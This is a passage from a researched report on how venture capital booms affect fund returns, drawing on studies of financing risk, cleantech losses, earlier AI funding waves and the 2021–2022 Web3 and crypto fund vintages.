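If the boom ends and nobody will pay for the second attempt, the startup closes, even though another $1 million would have had an expected payout of $2 million. The first investor's expected payout drops to $0.8 million, a 20% loss, although the startup's prospects haven't changed.

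The loss occurs because the investor expected later funding when agreeing to the price. An investor who expected no second round would have demanded 50% of the company for the first $1 million and broken even on average. Financing risk therefore lowers average returns only when investors in a boom underestimate the chance that later funding will be unavailable. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, investors judge this chance correctly, so the model explains why hot markets encourage risky investments without implying that these investments lose money on average.

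A startup can protect itself against a market downturn by raising more cash at the start. But its investors then lose the chance to stop funding it after a bad first result, and this chance is most valuable for the most experimental startups. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that these startups are therefore the most exposed to downturns.

### How funding dries up

A venture manager may refuse to fund a good startup in a slump because other managers are likely to refuse to fund its next round. If all managers expect this, the startup fails even though many of them have cash.

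Investors in venture funds contribute to the shortage. Janeway and colleagues describe a pension fund that wants 15% of its money in venture capital. If its listed shares lose value, its venture holdings may suddenly exceed 15%, because estimates of private companies' values change slowly. The pension fund then has reason to promise less to new venture funds, however good the opportunities are.

They also cite Townsend (2015), which found that after the internet boom, venture firms with more invested in information technology were more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as biotechnology startups. A crash in one sector can therefore hurt companies in other sectors.

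Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, tried to measure the damage across 148,880 US venture-backed startups from 2000 to 2023. Chen used a language model to score newspaper articles for signs that a startup might struggle to raise money, then trained smaller models on those scores. Chen applied the smaller models to 4.1 million articles to estimate each startup's probability of funding trouble in each quarter.

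Among startups that had raised money within the previous six quarters, a rise of ten percentage points in that probability increased the chance of failure by 0.55 percentage points a quarter, nearly three times the usual rate. It also slowed employment growth by 19.9% and reduced patents by 8%. Because these startups had recently raised money, the results suggest that expecting a funding shortage can harm them before their money runs out.

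News of funding trouble can also be a sign that a startup is doing badly, so Chen used swings in economic uncertainty, such as volatile oil prices and exchange rates, to isolate changes unrelated to the individual company. But uncertainty may also hurt startups by making their customers spend less. Chen found that the uncertainty shocks did not affect startups' results before they affected the measure of funding trouble, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The study measures the effect of funding worries in general and does not compare funds raised in booms with other funds.

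### Selling into the same market

Funds that invest in a boom often have to sell after it ends. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, startups were on average a little over two years old when they first raised money, and those that listed were a little over six when they did. That suggests a gap of roughly four years, short enough for funds that invested in 1996 to sell before the crash, but too long for those that invested in 1999.

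Funds of nearby vintages sell into the same markets, so nearly all of them must wait if the market for listings closes. Experienced managers seem to have some skill in avoiding this. Janeway and colleagues cite Lerner (1994), which found such managers especially good at listing companies near market peaks.

Sellers may also push prices down by selling at the same time. Janeway and colleagues report that venture funds paid out under $4 billion in the third quarter of 1999 and over $20 billion two quarters later. They cite Ofek and Richardson (2003), who linked the timing of the internet crash to the end of lock-up periods, during which insiders cannot sell shares in a newly listed company. It is hard to tell how much of the crash came from these sales rather than from investors' second thoughts about internet companies. The effect of general market conditions on fund exits is much better established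 than the effect of crowding among sellers.

### What managers do with more money

A larger fund can be hard to invest well. A venture firm can't quickly train more partners, so it often makes larger investments instead of more of them. In a 2003 chapter, Gompers and Lerner write that firms then give startups more money upfront, which weakens the firms' control over how it is spent, and share fewer deals with other venture firms, so fewer outsiders check their judgement.

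Investors seem to share deals only slightly less during booms. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, a startup's first round had an average of 2.20 investors in busy quarters and 2.21 in quiet ones. After they controlled for the size of the round and other factors, a 10% increase in activity reduced the number of investors by 0.3%, or by about 1% when they used buyout fundraising as an instrument. Gompers and Lerner regard sharing fewer deals as a loss of scrutiny, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think it may be sensible, because an investor who expects plenty of later funding has less need for partners with spare cash.

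Rapid growth also causes trouble within firms. The British firm Schroder Ventures expanded into new countries and technologies after 1985, and its teams came to see themselves as independent and sometimes refused to cooperate. The firm's eventual reorganisation was slow and painful. Gompers and Lerner offer this and similar cases as illustrations but did not measure how much such disputes reduced returns.

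One study tried to measure whether venture money produces less innovation in a boom. In data on 20 US manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992, the effect of venture capital on patenting was about 15% weaker when investment was in its top 1%. That top 1% is only five or six of the 560 combinations of industry and year. The result can be consistent with Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's finding that listed startups from busy quarters filed about 20% more patents. Those startups had also raised 59% more money, so they may well have produced fewer patents per dollar.

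Part of the lower yield may come from funding several companies with the same idea. Gompers and Lerner note that venture funds backed nine competing online pet food suppliers during the internet boom.

Fees give managers a reason to raise more than they can invest well. Suppose a manager charges 2% of the fund's size each year for ten years and keeps 20% of the profits. A $200 million fund pays $40 million in fees, and a $1 billion fund pays $200 million, even if every investment fails. The manager of the smaller fund would need to make $800 million in profit to earn that much. Fees take the same proportion of both funds, so a larger fund isn't automatically worse for investors, but its manager can do well even if the extra money earns little.

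Some of the best managers raise less than they could. Kaplan and Schoar found that good performance helps a manager raise a larger fund, but that top performers' funds grow proportionally less than those of average performers. Gompers and Lerner write that Kleiner Perkins and Greylock held back from rapid growth when they could easily have raised billions. It is unclear how much raising a larger fund hurts returns. Brown and colleagues found that funds above the median size did better than smaller ones, but they compared different managers, so the result doesn't show what happens when one manager's fund grows.

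People in the industry often go further and blame booms for a general loss of discipline. An undated post on the venture capital blog AVC, *Venture Fund Performance*, attributes the lower returns after the mid-1990s partly to competition from the many new funds attracted by the industry's success. Janeway and colleagues mention press accounts of venture firms competing for deals by promising founders that they will interfere less. There is some firmer evidence of the results, as founders' ownership has risen since the mid-2000s and more startups have share structures that give some holders extra votes. These changes can make a poor founder difficult to replace, but how much they cost investors is uncertain.

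Other evidence counts against a general loss of discipline. Gompers and others (2008), cited by Janeway and colleagues, studied the period from 1975 to 1998 and found that the venture firms with the most experience in an industry invested more when it became fashionable in the stock market, and that their investments did no worse as a result.

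## Earlier booms in a single sector

A single sector can boom and crash without much effect on the industry-wide totals that the fundraising studies use. For example, venture funds lost heavily on clean energy startups in the late 2000s, yet North American venture funds started in those years roughly matched the stock market or did a little better. Research on sector booms therefore relies on other evidence, such as how individual startups fared or the share prices of listed industries.

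### Specialists who followed the stock market

Venture managers watch the stock market because it indicates what a startup might sell for later. When newly listed biotechnology companies do well, for example, biotechnology startups look more attractive. Strong stock performance may mean that the industry's prospects have improved, or only that stock market investors temporarily favor it.

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2008), in *Venture capital investment cycles*, examined whether venture firms were following fads or responding to good opportunities. If they were following fads, firms that knew little about the industry should have responded most strongly, and the extra investments should have turned out worse. But firms with little experience, and firms whose experience was in other industries, responded less than specialists did, and the success rate did not fall significantly. The researchers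 concluded that venture firms were responding sensibly to good opportunities.

This is the main evidence that a sector boom can be justified, but it has limits. The data end in 1998, before the worst-performing funds of the internet boom started in 1999 and 2000. A startup counts as a success if it went public or was acquired, whatever the fund paid for its shares, so the success rate would not reflect the higher prices that Gompers and Lerner found when money was plentiful.

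The result is also hard to reconcile with Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's finding that even experienced investors had more failures in busy periods. Their sample runs to 2004 and includes the internet crash, which may explain much of the difference.

### Listed industries after their shares doubled

Share prices give a much longer record of sector booms. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tests the economist Eugene Fama's view that nobody has found a reliable way to identify a bubble before it bursts. Among all US industries since 1928, it finds 40 episodes in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the overall market by at least 100 percentage points, from car makers in 1928 to coal in 2008.

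The researchers call it a crash if an industry's shares fell by 40% or more at any point in the next two years. Of the 40 episodes, 21 (53%) ended in a crash, compared with 14% for an ordinary two-year period. Yet the average return over those two years was zero, the same as the overall market's.

The average held up partly because the 19 industries that did not crash gained an average of 46% over two years, while the 21 that crashed lost an average of 42%. The average across all 40 was therefore (21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) / 40 = −0.2%. An investor who stayed out of every industry that had doubled would have avoided software in 1999, which lost 36% over the next two years, but would also have missed software in 1978, which gained another 128%.

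Prices also often climb a long way after a boom has become obvious. In the episodes that crashed, shares rose another 30% on average after they met the researchers' definition of a boom, and peaked about six months after meeting it. Precious metal shares met it in December 1979, rose a further 108% and then lost almost half their value. That counts as a crash, although someone who bought in December 1979 was still 9% ahead two years later.

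The average looks worse after larger rises, and worse against Treasury bills (short-term US government debt) than against the stock market.

| Rise in two years, in total and relative to the market | Episodes | Share that crashed | Next two years, relative to the market | Next two years, relative to Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | | 14% | +4% | +21% |
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | +3% | +11% |
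| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | +1% | 0% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 0% | −10% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | −14% | −30% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | −10% | −28% |

The rise in crashes is clear, but the low returns in the last two rows are less certain because they come from so few episodes. The last column falls much faster than the one before it because sector booms tend to happen during general market rallies, and the whole market did badly afterwards. Similarly, venture funds raised in booms look worse in absolute terms than when compared with listed shares.

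Some features of a boom helped to distinguish the industries that crashed from those that did not. In the industries that crashed, share prices had risen faster in the final year and become more volatile, and young companies had gained more than older ones. More of the companies had issued new shares (34%, against 22% in the industries that did not crash), and the stock market as a whole was more expensive relative to earnings. Heavy trading and fast sales growth were common whether or not a crash followed, so neither helped to distinguish the two groups.

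With eleven features and only 40 episodes, a few features could look useful by chance. The episodes are also not independent, because four of the industries were part of the same internet boom. After a correction for the number of features tested, five still predicted an industry's later return in the US data, but none predicted its return relative to the market. In 107 episodes from 31 other countries, 53 of which crashed, seven features did predict the return relative to the market.

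These results apply only loosely to venture funds. Unlike an owner of listed shares, a venture fund that buys late in a boom usually cannot sell while prices are still rising, so it is more likely to be holding its shares when prices crash. However, it may keep them long enough for the industry to recover.

### Clean technology from 2006 to 2011

Clean technology, or cleantech, startups work on products such as solar panels, batteries, biofuels and energy-saving software. Venture firms rushed into the sector when fuel prices were rising and governments were offering subsidies. According to Clean Energy Trust, a US organisation that promotes the sector, venture firms put $123 million into the first rounds of 16 new companies in 2006 and nearly $1 billion into those of more than 100 in 2008. From 2009 they funded barely 25 new companies a year.

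Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, estimated that venture firms spent more than $25 billion on cleantech startups from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it. Their detailed calculations cover investors in each company's A round (its first large funding round) and compare cleantech with software and medical startups from the same years. More than 90% of the cleantech companies that raised an A round after 2007 failed to return the money those investors put in.

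Results depended heavily on what the company did.

| Type of cleantech company | Returned to A-round investors per $1 |
|---|---|
| Software, or devices that depend on it | about $3.50 |
| Financing and building projects such as solar farms | $0.25 |
| Other, including recycling and consulting | $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals or processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

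The cleantech companies funded in 2010 had an IRR of 45% with Nest included and −23% without it. Google bought Nest, which makes self-adjusting thermostats, for $3.2 billion in 2014.

Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons why companies built on new science and engineering failed. The technology took longer to develop than the three to five years investors were willing to wait. The companies often needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. They competed on price with cheap silicon solar panels or with oil and gas, which left very little profit. And the utilities and industrial companies that might have bought them rarely did. Fewer than 4% of cleantech companies found a buyer on good terms, compared with 6% of medical startups, which drug companies often buy before regulators approve a product.

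The researchers argue that most of these companies failed for reasons unrelated to the wider economy, but that is hard to establish. During the same years, natural gas prices fell, Chinese manufacturers produced far more solar panels than the market needed, and the financial crisis made it harder to borrow for factories. A company with thin margins and a large factory to pay for would have suffered from all three. The shortage of buyers also explains less than it first appears to, because the difference between 4% and 6% is small.

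The size of the losses is also uncertain. About 90% of the companies in the data had neither closed nor exited. The researchers treated any that had raised no money for three years as worthless, and left out those that had raised money more recently. They also assumed that A-round investors still owned 12% of each company at exit, and that a sale at an undisclosed price returned what investors had paid. They applied the same rules to all three sectors, so the finding that cleantech did worse than software is more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

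The result also depends on which years are included. Tesla raised its Series A in 2004, two years before the period starts, and investors in that round would have made about 26 times their money when the company listed in 2010.

The cleantech boom only partly supports the claim that booms cause losses. Investors put in a great deal of money quickly and lost most of it, but software companies in the same boom did well. Cleantech startups also raised about as much as software and medical startups at similar stages, so investors do not seem to have given each company unusually large sums. Most of the losses came from companies that needed more time and money than a venture fund can usually provide. The boom may still have added to the losses by encouraging funds to back many of these companies before the first ones had been tested in the market.

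### Earlier waves of AI funding

AI has also had several earlier investment booms. One record of them is *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles"), a 2026 study by the Chinese publication 动察Beating. The business news site Huxiu carried it in December.

The team picked out the significant companies in each of about fifteen waves since 1956, using industry rankings, stock exchange lists, databases of failed companies and research reports. It then traced each company's funding, valuations, founders and fate. The resulting database has 1,742 funding and valuation events. Because the team looked for significant companies, the database probably misses many small startups that failed without attracting attention.

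The team measured the waves by adding up funding by type of AI and year, in 2025 dollars. Of the 84 yearly totals it could compare with the year before, 14 had fallen by more than half. Companies selling AI and automation software to businesses raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years, a fall of 86%. Funding for computer vision, such as face recognition, peaked in 2020 and fell by 67% over the next two years. Funding for healthcare AI peaked in 2021 and then fell by 75%. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021 and $1.7 billion in 2023, a fall of 85%.

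Total AI funding fell much less. Stanford University's AI Index, cited by 动察Beating, puts private investment in AI at $145.4 billion in 2021, $104.3 billion in 2023 and $344.7 billion in 2025. Much of the money moved from one kind of AI to another. It left the field altogether only in the late 1980s, when cheaper general-purpose computers replaced the specialised machines that AI companies were selling. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

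Funding later returned to some of these sectors. Self-driving companies raised $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, more than in 2021, and funding for AI drug discovery rose from $0.1 billion in 2022 to $8.9 billion in 2026. But most of the new money went to a few companies. From 2016 to 2021, 35 self-driving companies raised money, and the largest recipient, Cruise, took 23% of it. From 2024 to 2026, 30 companies raised money, and Waymo took 68%. Cruise lost more than $10 billion and did not survive as an independent company. A fund that had invested only in companies that failed after the first boom would have gained nothing from the second.

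Slow technical progress helps explain why the first wave of self-driving ended badly. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021, and in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they had backed. In a collection of 95 dated promises about self-driving, six had come true. Across all of AI, the median unfulfilled promise had already taken 3.7 times as long as its maker had said. A technology promised in three years may therefore arrive after a ten-year fund is due to close.

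The team also found that larger companies had absorbed 60% of the companies that stopped operating independently before 2010, 83% of those that did so in the 2010s, 77% from 2020 to 2022 and 70% since 2023. The shares were lower for computer vision (56%) and self-driving (64%), where most of the rest closed or went bankrupt.

These percentages overstate success because they leave out companies that still exist but have stalled. An earlier study by the same publication, 动察Beating's *谁是中国VC的自己人* (2026), on whom Chinese venture firms choose to back, followed every company in a group of 391 Chinese AI companies that leading venture firms had backed from 2014 to 2020. Only 3.8%, or about 15, had listed or been acquired. Another 78% had closed or had raised no money for at least three years. Some of those may be profitable businesses that don't need more funding, but few are likely to have returned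 much cash to their investors.

Neither study measures fund returns, which would require knowing the price each fund paid, the stake it still held at the end and when it received cash. What happens to a company can be a poor guide to all of these. Hewlett-Packard bought the British data analysis company Autonomy for about $11 billion in 2011 and wrote off $8.8 billion of that a year later, but Autonomy's shareholders had already sold, so the loss fell on Hewlett-Packard. Symbolics, a bankrupt maker of AI computers, sold its assets for about $535,000 in 1995, but its shareholders received nothing.

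## The Web3 boom of 2021 and what its investors got back

Studies of cleantech and of earlier AI booms judge them mainly by what happened to the companies. For Web3, some data on fund returns is also available, but it is incomplete because most of the money went into funds that started in 2021 and 2022 and are still running.

### What Web3 investors bought

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so no single company controls it. Bitcoin's blockchain records payments in one currency. Later blockchains can also run programs, and by 2021 startups were using them for lending without a bank (decentralised finance, or DeFi), digital collectibles called NFTs, and games whose players could own and trade items. Supporters called these services Web3 because they hoped to replace an internet run by a few large companies.

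Published funding figures usually cover the whole crypto sector, which includes Web3 in the narrow sense as well as exchanges, lenders and other financial companies that deal in crypto.

Investors bought shares in these startups, but many also received tokens, which are tradable units on a blockchain. Holders may use tokens to pay for a service or vote on how a project is run, or hold them in the hope that the price rises. Once a token trades on an exchange, an investor can sell it without waiting for the company to be sold or listed on a stock market. According to *Unlocking Innovation with Blockchain and Crypto Venture Capital Funds*, published in November 2025 by Cambridge Associates, a firm that advises pension funds and endowments, token launches often come much sooner than ordinary listings. Swings in token prices can affect a fund's results as early as its third year, long before most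 ordinary exits.

A fund can lose money even on tokens that start trading early. Suppose it pays $5 million for 5% of a project's tokens, and two years later the tokens start trading at a price that values all of them at $2 billion. The fund's holding is worth $100 million, 20 times its cost, and the manager can report that gain at once. But early investors have usually agreed not to sell for some time, and after that they can sell only in instalments. If the price has dropped 90% by the time the fund can sell, it collects $10 million, twice what it paid. If the price has dropped 97%, it collects $3 million and loses $2 million.

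*Crypto VC Funds Report* (Le, 2024), a PitchBook study, describes managers who received tokens during the boom and still held them when prices collapsed in 2022. Some were not yet allowed to sell, and others expected prices to rise. Even bitcoin, which is usually steadier than newer tokens, lost 77% between November 2021 and November 2022. Cambridge Associates counts that as one of 11 falls of more than 50% since 2011.

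### How much money went into startups

Galaxy, a financial company that trades and invests in crypto, counts the venture money that goes into crypto startups each quarter.

| Quarter | Invested in crypto startups | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 (peak) | about $12 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2022 | $5.5 billion | 518 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | $1.975 billion | 376 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $8.5 billion | 425 |
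| First quarter of 2026 | about $4 billion | 355 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $4.5 billion | 296 |

Investment fell by 84% in eighteen months. Galaxy's *Crypto & Blockchain Venture Capital* for the third quarter of 2023 also reports that startups raised less over the previous four quarters combined than in the first quarter of 2022.

Venture funding for crypto has grown since then, but a few large deals account for much of it. Galaxy's *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital* for the last quarter of 2025 puts that year's total at about $20 billion, more than double the 2023 figure. Revolut, a British banking app that offers crypto among many other services, received $3 billion of that. Eleven deals accounted for 85% of funding in the last quarter of 2025. The latest figures come from *Crypto Venture Investment Fell 20% to $4.5 Billion in the Third Quarter* (2026), an article on the trade site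 HedgeCo.Net about Galaxy's data. Investors put $14.5 billion into crypto startups in the first nine months of 2026, about the same pace as in 2025. Mature companies received about 75% of the third-quarter money.

Web3 in the narrow sense has not shared much in the recovery. Galaxy groups it with NFTs, games and similar projects. In the third quarter of 2022, this category raised $1.1 billion and accounted for 202 of 518 deals, according to Galaxy's *Crypto & Blockchain Venture Capital* (Maskal, 2022). A year later it raised $266.5 million. In the first quarter of 2026, it had 39 of 355 deals, while companies that run exchanges or offer trading and lending took about $2.6 billion of the $4 billion raised (Galaxy, 2026). A fund that bought game and collectibles startups in 2021 therefore benefits little from the rise in total funding.

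### When early-stage investors preferred Web3 to AI

At the height of the boom, in the third quarter of 2021, early-stage Web3 and DeFi startups raised $1.26 billion, about six times the $212.8 million that went to early-stage AI startups, according to PitchBook figures reported in *Some venture capitalists are shifting their focus and funds away from A.I* (Vanian, 2022). PitchBook analyst Brendan Burke said some investors saw Web3 as a basic change in how people use computers and AI as an addition to existing software. He added that AI had perhaps not grown as fast as investors had expected a few years earlier.

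The comparison covers one quarter and only the youngest companies, and AI as a whole still attracted plenty of private money in 2021. Still, these early-stage investors were turning away from AI about a year before the release of ChatGPT made it the most sought-after sector in venture capital. Their preference poorly predicted which technology would attract the next wave of money, although this does not mean that their Web3 investments lost money.

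### The funds that raised money at the peak

Le's figures for specialist crypto venture funds show how suddenly fund investors arrived and left.

| Year | Raised by crypto venture funds | Funds |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 billion | 42 |
| 2019 | $2.5 billion | 38 |
| 2020 | $1.4 billion | 37 |
| 2021 | $14.8 billion | 126 |
| 2022 | $23.7 billion | 163 |
| 2023 | $2.6 billion | 49 |

The 2022 total exceeded those of the previous eight years combined, and much of the money arrived after token prices had peaked in November 2021. However, Le's list of the largest funds includes a $2 billion fund belonging to FTX, a crypto exchange, and a $750 million fund belonging to Celsius, a crypto lender, both of which collapsed in 2022. These two funds make up 12% of that year's total, and company-owned funds like them may hold the company's own money instead of commitments from pension funds and endowments.

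In each of the five years to 2024, firms that had launched fewer than four funds accounted for at least 77% of new crypto funds. The Block's *Why raising a crypto VC fund is harder now* describes 2021 as a year when almost anyone could raise one, often without much experience. Kaplan and Schoar's older evidence suggests that returns at newer firms like these suffer most when many funds start at once.

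Crypto managers also raised new funds quickly in 2021, when the median gap between a manager's funds was 1.1 years, compared with 2.4 years in 2024. A manager who invests most of a fund within a year buys nearly everything at that year's prices, while one who takes three or four years buys some of it after prices have fallen.

The size of crypto funds was a further difficulty. Le estimates that a $1 billion crypto fund has to invest $25 million to $50 million at a time, and few crypto startups were big enough to use that much. Such a fund has to accept high valuations or make larger investments than its managers would like. Maskal found that the median valuation of crypto startups in the third quarter of 2022 was well above that of venture-backed startups generally, and had fallen only 3% since the previous quarter, against 9% for all startups. Galaxy's *Crypto & Blockchain Venture Capital*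 for the second quarter of 2023 put the median pre-money valuation at $17.93 million, the lowest since early 2021.

Galaxy's median valuation for the last quarter of 2025 was $70 million, higher than in 2021. But Galaxy had valuations for only about a tenth of the deals, most of them for mature companies, so much of the increase may come from the kind of company in the sample rather than from a recovery.

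### From paper gains to cash

Paper returns can differ greatly from cash returns, as shown by the first crypto fund of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large US venture firm. The firm started the fund in 2018 with $350 million. Blockworks' *Flagship A16z Crypto Fund Lost 40% in First Half of 2022* (2022), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the fund was worth more than ten times that amount at the end of 2021 and then lost about 40% in six months.

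By September 2024 the fund's investors had received several times their money in cash. Renbarger and Newcomer (2025) obtained Andreessen Horowitz's payout figures for *Andreessen Horowitz DPI Numbers Show Pre-2015 Vintages & Crypto Driving Returns*. *Top crypto VCs like Paradigm and a16z see portfolio values shrink* (Weiss, 2026) gives the fund's DPI, the cash paid out per dollar paid in, as 5.4 after fees. If the manager had called the whole $350 million, investors received about $1.9 billion. Most funds of that age in Carta's data have yet to pay back the original investment. The collapse of 2022 cut the fund's paper value by billions, but the fund was still among the best of its age.

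But that fund was small. Andreessen Horowitz raised $515 million for its second crypto fund in 2020, $2.2 billion for its third in 2021 and $4.5 billion for its fourth in May 2022. If the first fund pays out nothing more, its profit will be about $1.5 billion, and a 34% loss on the fourth fund would wipe that out. For an investor who put money into each fund in proportion to its size, the overall return depends mostly on the fourth. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole industry.

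Evidence on the fourth fund's performance is thin. Coinlive, summarising an article in *The Information*, reports that by some measures it has outperformed other funds raised between 2020 and 2022, though only on paper. One reason may be that the manager invested slowly, since a fund raised near a market peak doesn't have to buy near it. According to Unchained's *a16z crypto closes $2.2 billion fund*, the firm was still investing the 2022 money when it closed its fifth crypto fund.

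#### FTX and Circle

FTX was the boom's most famous failure. Investors valued the exchange at $32 billion in January 2022, and it filed for bankruptcy that November. A court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. In a bankruptcy, customers and lenders are repaid before shareholders, so FTX's venture investors could expect to lose nearly all the money they had put into it.

Even this loss was limited for a diversified fund. Sequoia Capital, one of the backers, wrote its stake down to zero and told its investors that the fund with the largest holding had put less than 3% of its committed money into FTX. The damage also spread through the wider market. Le lists the collapses of FTX, Celsius and BlockFi, another crypto lender, among the reasons that fund investors held back in 2023. Few projects launched tokens in late 2022 and for much of 2023, so managers had little cash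 to pay out and little to show when they asked investors for more money.

Circle is the main success to set against FTX. It issues a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one US dollar. It listed on the stock market in June 2025, and Cambridge Associates reports that its market value then rose from $7 billion to $60 billion, with large gains for its venture investors. The $60 billion figure overstates what they could collect, since lock-up periods usually delay sales by early shareholders. Circle was twelve years old when it listed, so its first backers had invested long before Web3 became popular and waited as long as investors in any slow-growing startup.

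Some of the proceeds have reached fund investors. Five companies backed by Pantera Capital, a crypto specialist, went public, including Circle and BitGo, which stores crypto for institutions. Weiss reports that Pantera paid out money in 2025 as a result. Fortune's *Why crypto VCs are fretting about distributions* (2024) reports that Polychain, another specialist, began paying out 44% of one of its funds in 2024, and that managers were under pressure to prove that crypto could produce cash.

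#### Why a manager's total assets are a poor guide

Several crypto managers' funds were much smaller at the end of 2025, which can happen because a fund returned cash to investors or because its holdings lost value. Andreessen Horowitz's four crypto funds held $9.5 billion, almost 40% less than a year earlier. Part of the drop came from payouts, which one of Weiss's sources says the firm timed to match that year's high crypto prices.

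Multicoin Capital's assets follow the market more closely. They almost tripled in 2021 to nearly $9 billion, fell sharply after FTX failed, recovered over the next two years, and then more than halved in 2025 to nearly $2.7 billion. Multicoin also runs a hedge fund, so these changes don't reflect venture investments alone. Haun Ventures was the only large manager Weiss examined whose assets grew in 2025, by more than 30% to almost $2.5 billion. It was raising a new $1 billion fund that year, so new commitments from investors may explain much of the growth.

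### What crypto funds have earned as a group

Cambridge Associates has the broadest set of crypto fund returns, covering 83 funds of the 2014 to 2023 vintages, and compares them with 1,439 other venture funds from the same years. All returns are after fees and run to 30 June 2025.

| | Crypto funds | Other venture funds |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled IRR over five years | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Pooled IRR over ten years | 21.2% | 14.4% |
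| *Ten-year IRR of individual funds:* | | |
| Better than three quarters of funds | 25.8% | 16.4% |
| Median | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| Better than one quarter of funds | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Pooled ten-year IRR compared with the S&P 500 | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 points lower |

On these figures, crypto funds beat both other venture funds and the stock market, and the typical crypto fund did better than the typical non-crypto fund. Returns also varied a little more among crypto funds, and one in twenty earned 49.7% a year or more.

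This record counts against the claim that Web3 proves hot sectors ruin fund investors, but it is weaker than it looks for money invested at the peak.

#### The dates and the pool

A five-year pooled IRR counts the estimated value of all the funds' holdings in June 2020 as a payment in, adds the money investors paid in later, and compares these with payouts and the estimated value of holdings in June 2025. Both dates raise the measured return on crypto. Bitcoin's price rose more than tenfold between them, and the market slide that cut several managers' assets did not begin until October 2025. Cambridge Associates attributes part of the outperformance to exceptional gains in the crypto market.

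Pooling can also hide poor returns on money invested at the peak. Suppose crypto funds held $10 billion of startups and tokens in mid-2020 and invested another $30 billion at the end of 2021. By mid-2025, the older holdings are worth $50 billion and the newer ones are still worth $30 billion. The pooled five-year IRR is then about 19%, close to the real figure, even though the money invested at the peak has earned nothing in three and a half years. The amounts are invented, but the assumed fivefold gain on the older holdings is modest compared with bitcoin's over the same period.

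#### Which funds are in the sample

Cambridge Associates includes only funds that it considers good enough for institutions. Its comparison of multiples covers 74 crypto funds of the 2018 to 2024 vintages, while Le's PitchBook data show 479 crypto funds raised between 2018 and August 2024. The comparison probably underrepresents the many first-time managers who raised small funds in 2021. Cambridge Associates also uses the results to argue that its readers should consider crypto funds, and it suggests investing up to 1% to 2% of a total portfolio in them.

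#### The 2018 vintage

Cambridge Associates gives an IRR for only one vintage, 2018, at 39% a year since the funds began. It attributes this return to the crash in token prices, which let the funds buy at lower prices with fewer competitors and then sell during the recovery.

That supports the advice to invest when others won't, but the 2018 funds did not start in a quiet year for fundraising. In Le's figures, crypto funds raised $2.8 billion in 2018, a record at the time and more than twice the total for the previous four years. An investor who avoided record fundraising years would have missed the best crypto vintage. 2018 was different because prices fell soon after the money arrived, while managers still had most of it to invest. Holding back that year would have been a similar mistake to the one Brown and colleagues' contrarian investor made in 1997 and 1998.

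#### The 2021 and 2022 vintages

Cambridge Associates charts TVPI and DPI by vintage for the funds most relevant to the Web3 comparison, but doesn't give the exact figures. It describes TVPI as generally robust across the vintages and payouts as modest. The firm says low payouts are normal in venture capital, but tokens were supposed to let crypto funds pay out sooner.

Scattered reports suggest very uneven results. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quotes an investor at L1 Digital, which had put money into 11 crypto funds. By March 2024 only two had paid anything out. A 2019 fund had returned 2.5 times its investors' money, and a 2021 fund about 1.5 times. Ordinary venture funds almost never return more than the original investment within three years, but tokens make it possible. The investor added that funds holding mainly shares tend to take longer to pay out than those holding tokens. The Block later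 reported that many of the crypto funds raised in 2021 had not returned capital.

The 2021 and 2022 vintages may also turn out differently, and a single result for "Web3 funds" would hide that difference. Managers who raised money early in 2021 and invested it within a year bought at the highest prices. Those who closed funds in the first half of 2022 could buy through the downturn, much as the 2018 funds did, if they invested slowly.

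### Funds without much crypto did badly too

Poor results for 2021 and 2022 funds are not limited to crypto. Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance*, which covers venture funds of every kind, puts the median IRR at 0.5% for the 2021 vintage and 0.1% for 2022. Both medians had previously been negative. About 25% of the 2021 funds had begun paying out money to investors, up from 14% a year earlier.

At 0.5% a year, $100 invested at the end of 2021 would have been worth about $102 in September 2025. The same $100 in the S&P 500, with dividends, would have grown to almost $150, which gives a PME of about 0.7. The exact PME differs from fund to fund because managers call money over several years, but the median 2021 fund was weak both in absolute terms and against listed shares. AngelList's later median for the same vintage is better, but not by enough to change this conclusion much.

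Sourcery's *Carta's VC fund performance*, a newsletter summary of earlier Carta data, reports a median IRR of −0.3% for the 2021 vintage after three years, compared with 20% or more for earlier vintages at a similar age. Part of that gap is due to timing, because the 2018 vintage turned three at the height of the boom and the 2021 vintage turned three after valuations had fallen.

Carta's *Should investors be concerned about 2021 venture funds?* attributes the funds' performance to many managers buying at record valuations, spending their money very quickly and then being caught by the general fall in technology valuations in mid-2022. Some of their startups have struggled ever since to regain their old valuations. Crypto investors went through the same three steps in a more extreme form.

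The fall affected established funds as well as new ones. TrueBridge Capital's *Sobering in the short term*, using Cambridge Associates data, reports that the venture industry had negative returns for seven consecutive quarters up to the third quarter of 2023.

### How much of the damage came from Web3?

Interest rates rose, startup valuations fell in every sector, and crypto had its own crash, all at about the same time. Nobody appears to have separated the effects of these events on fund returns, but the available figures allow a rough judgement.

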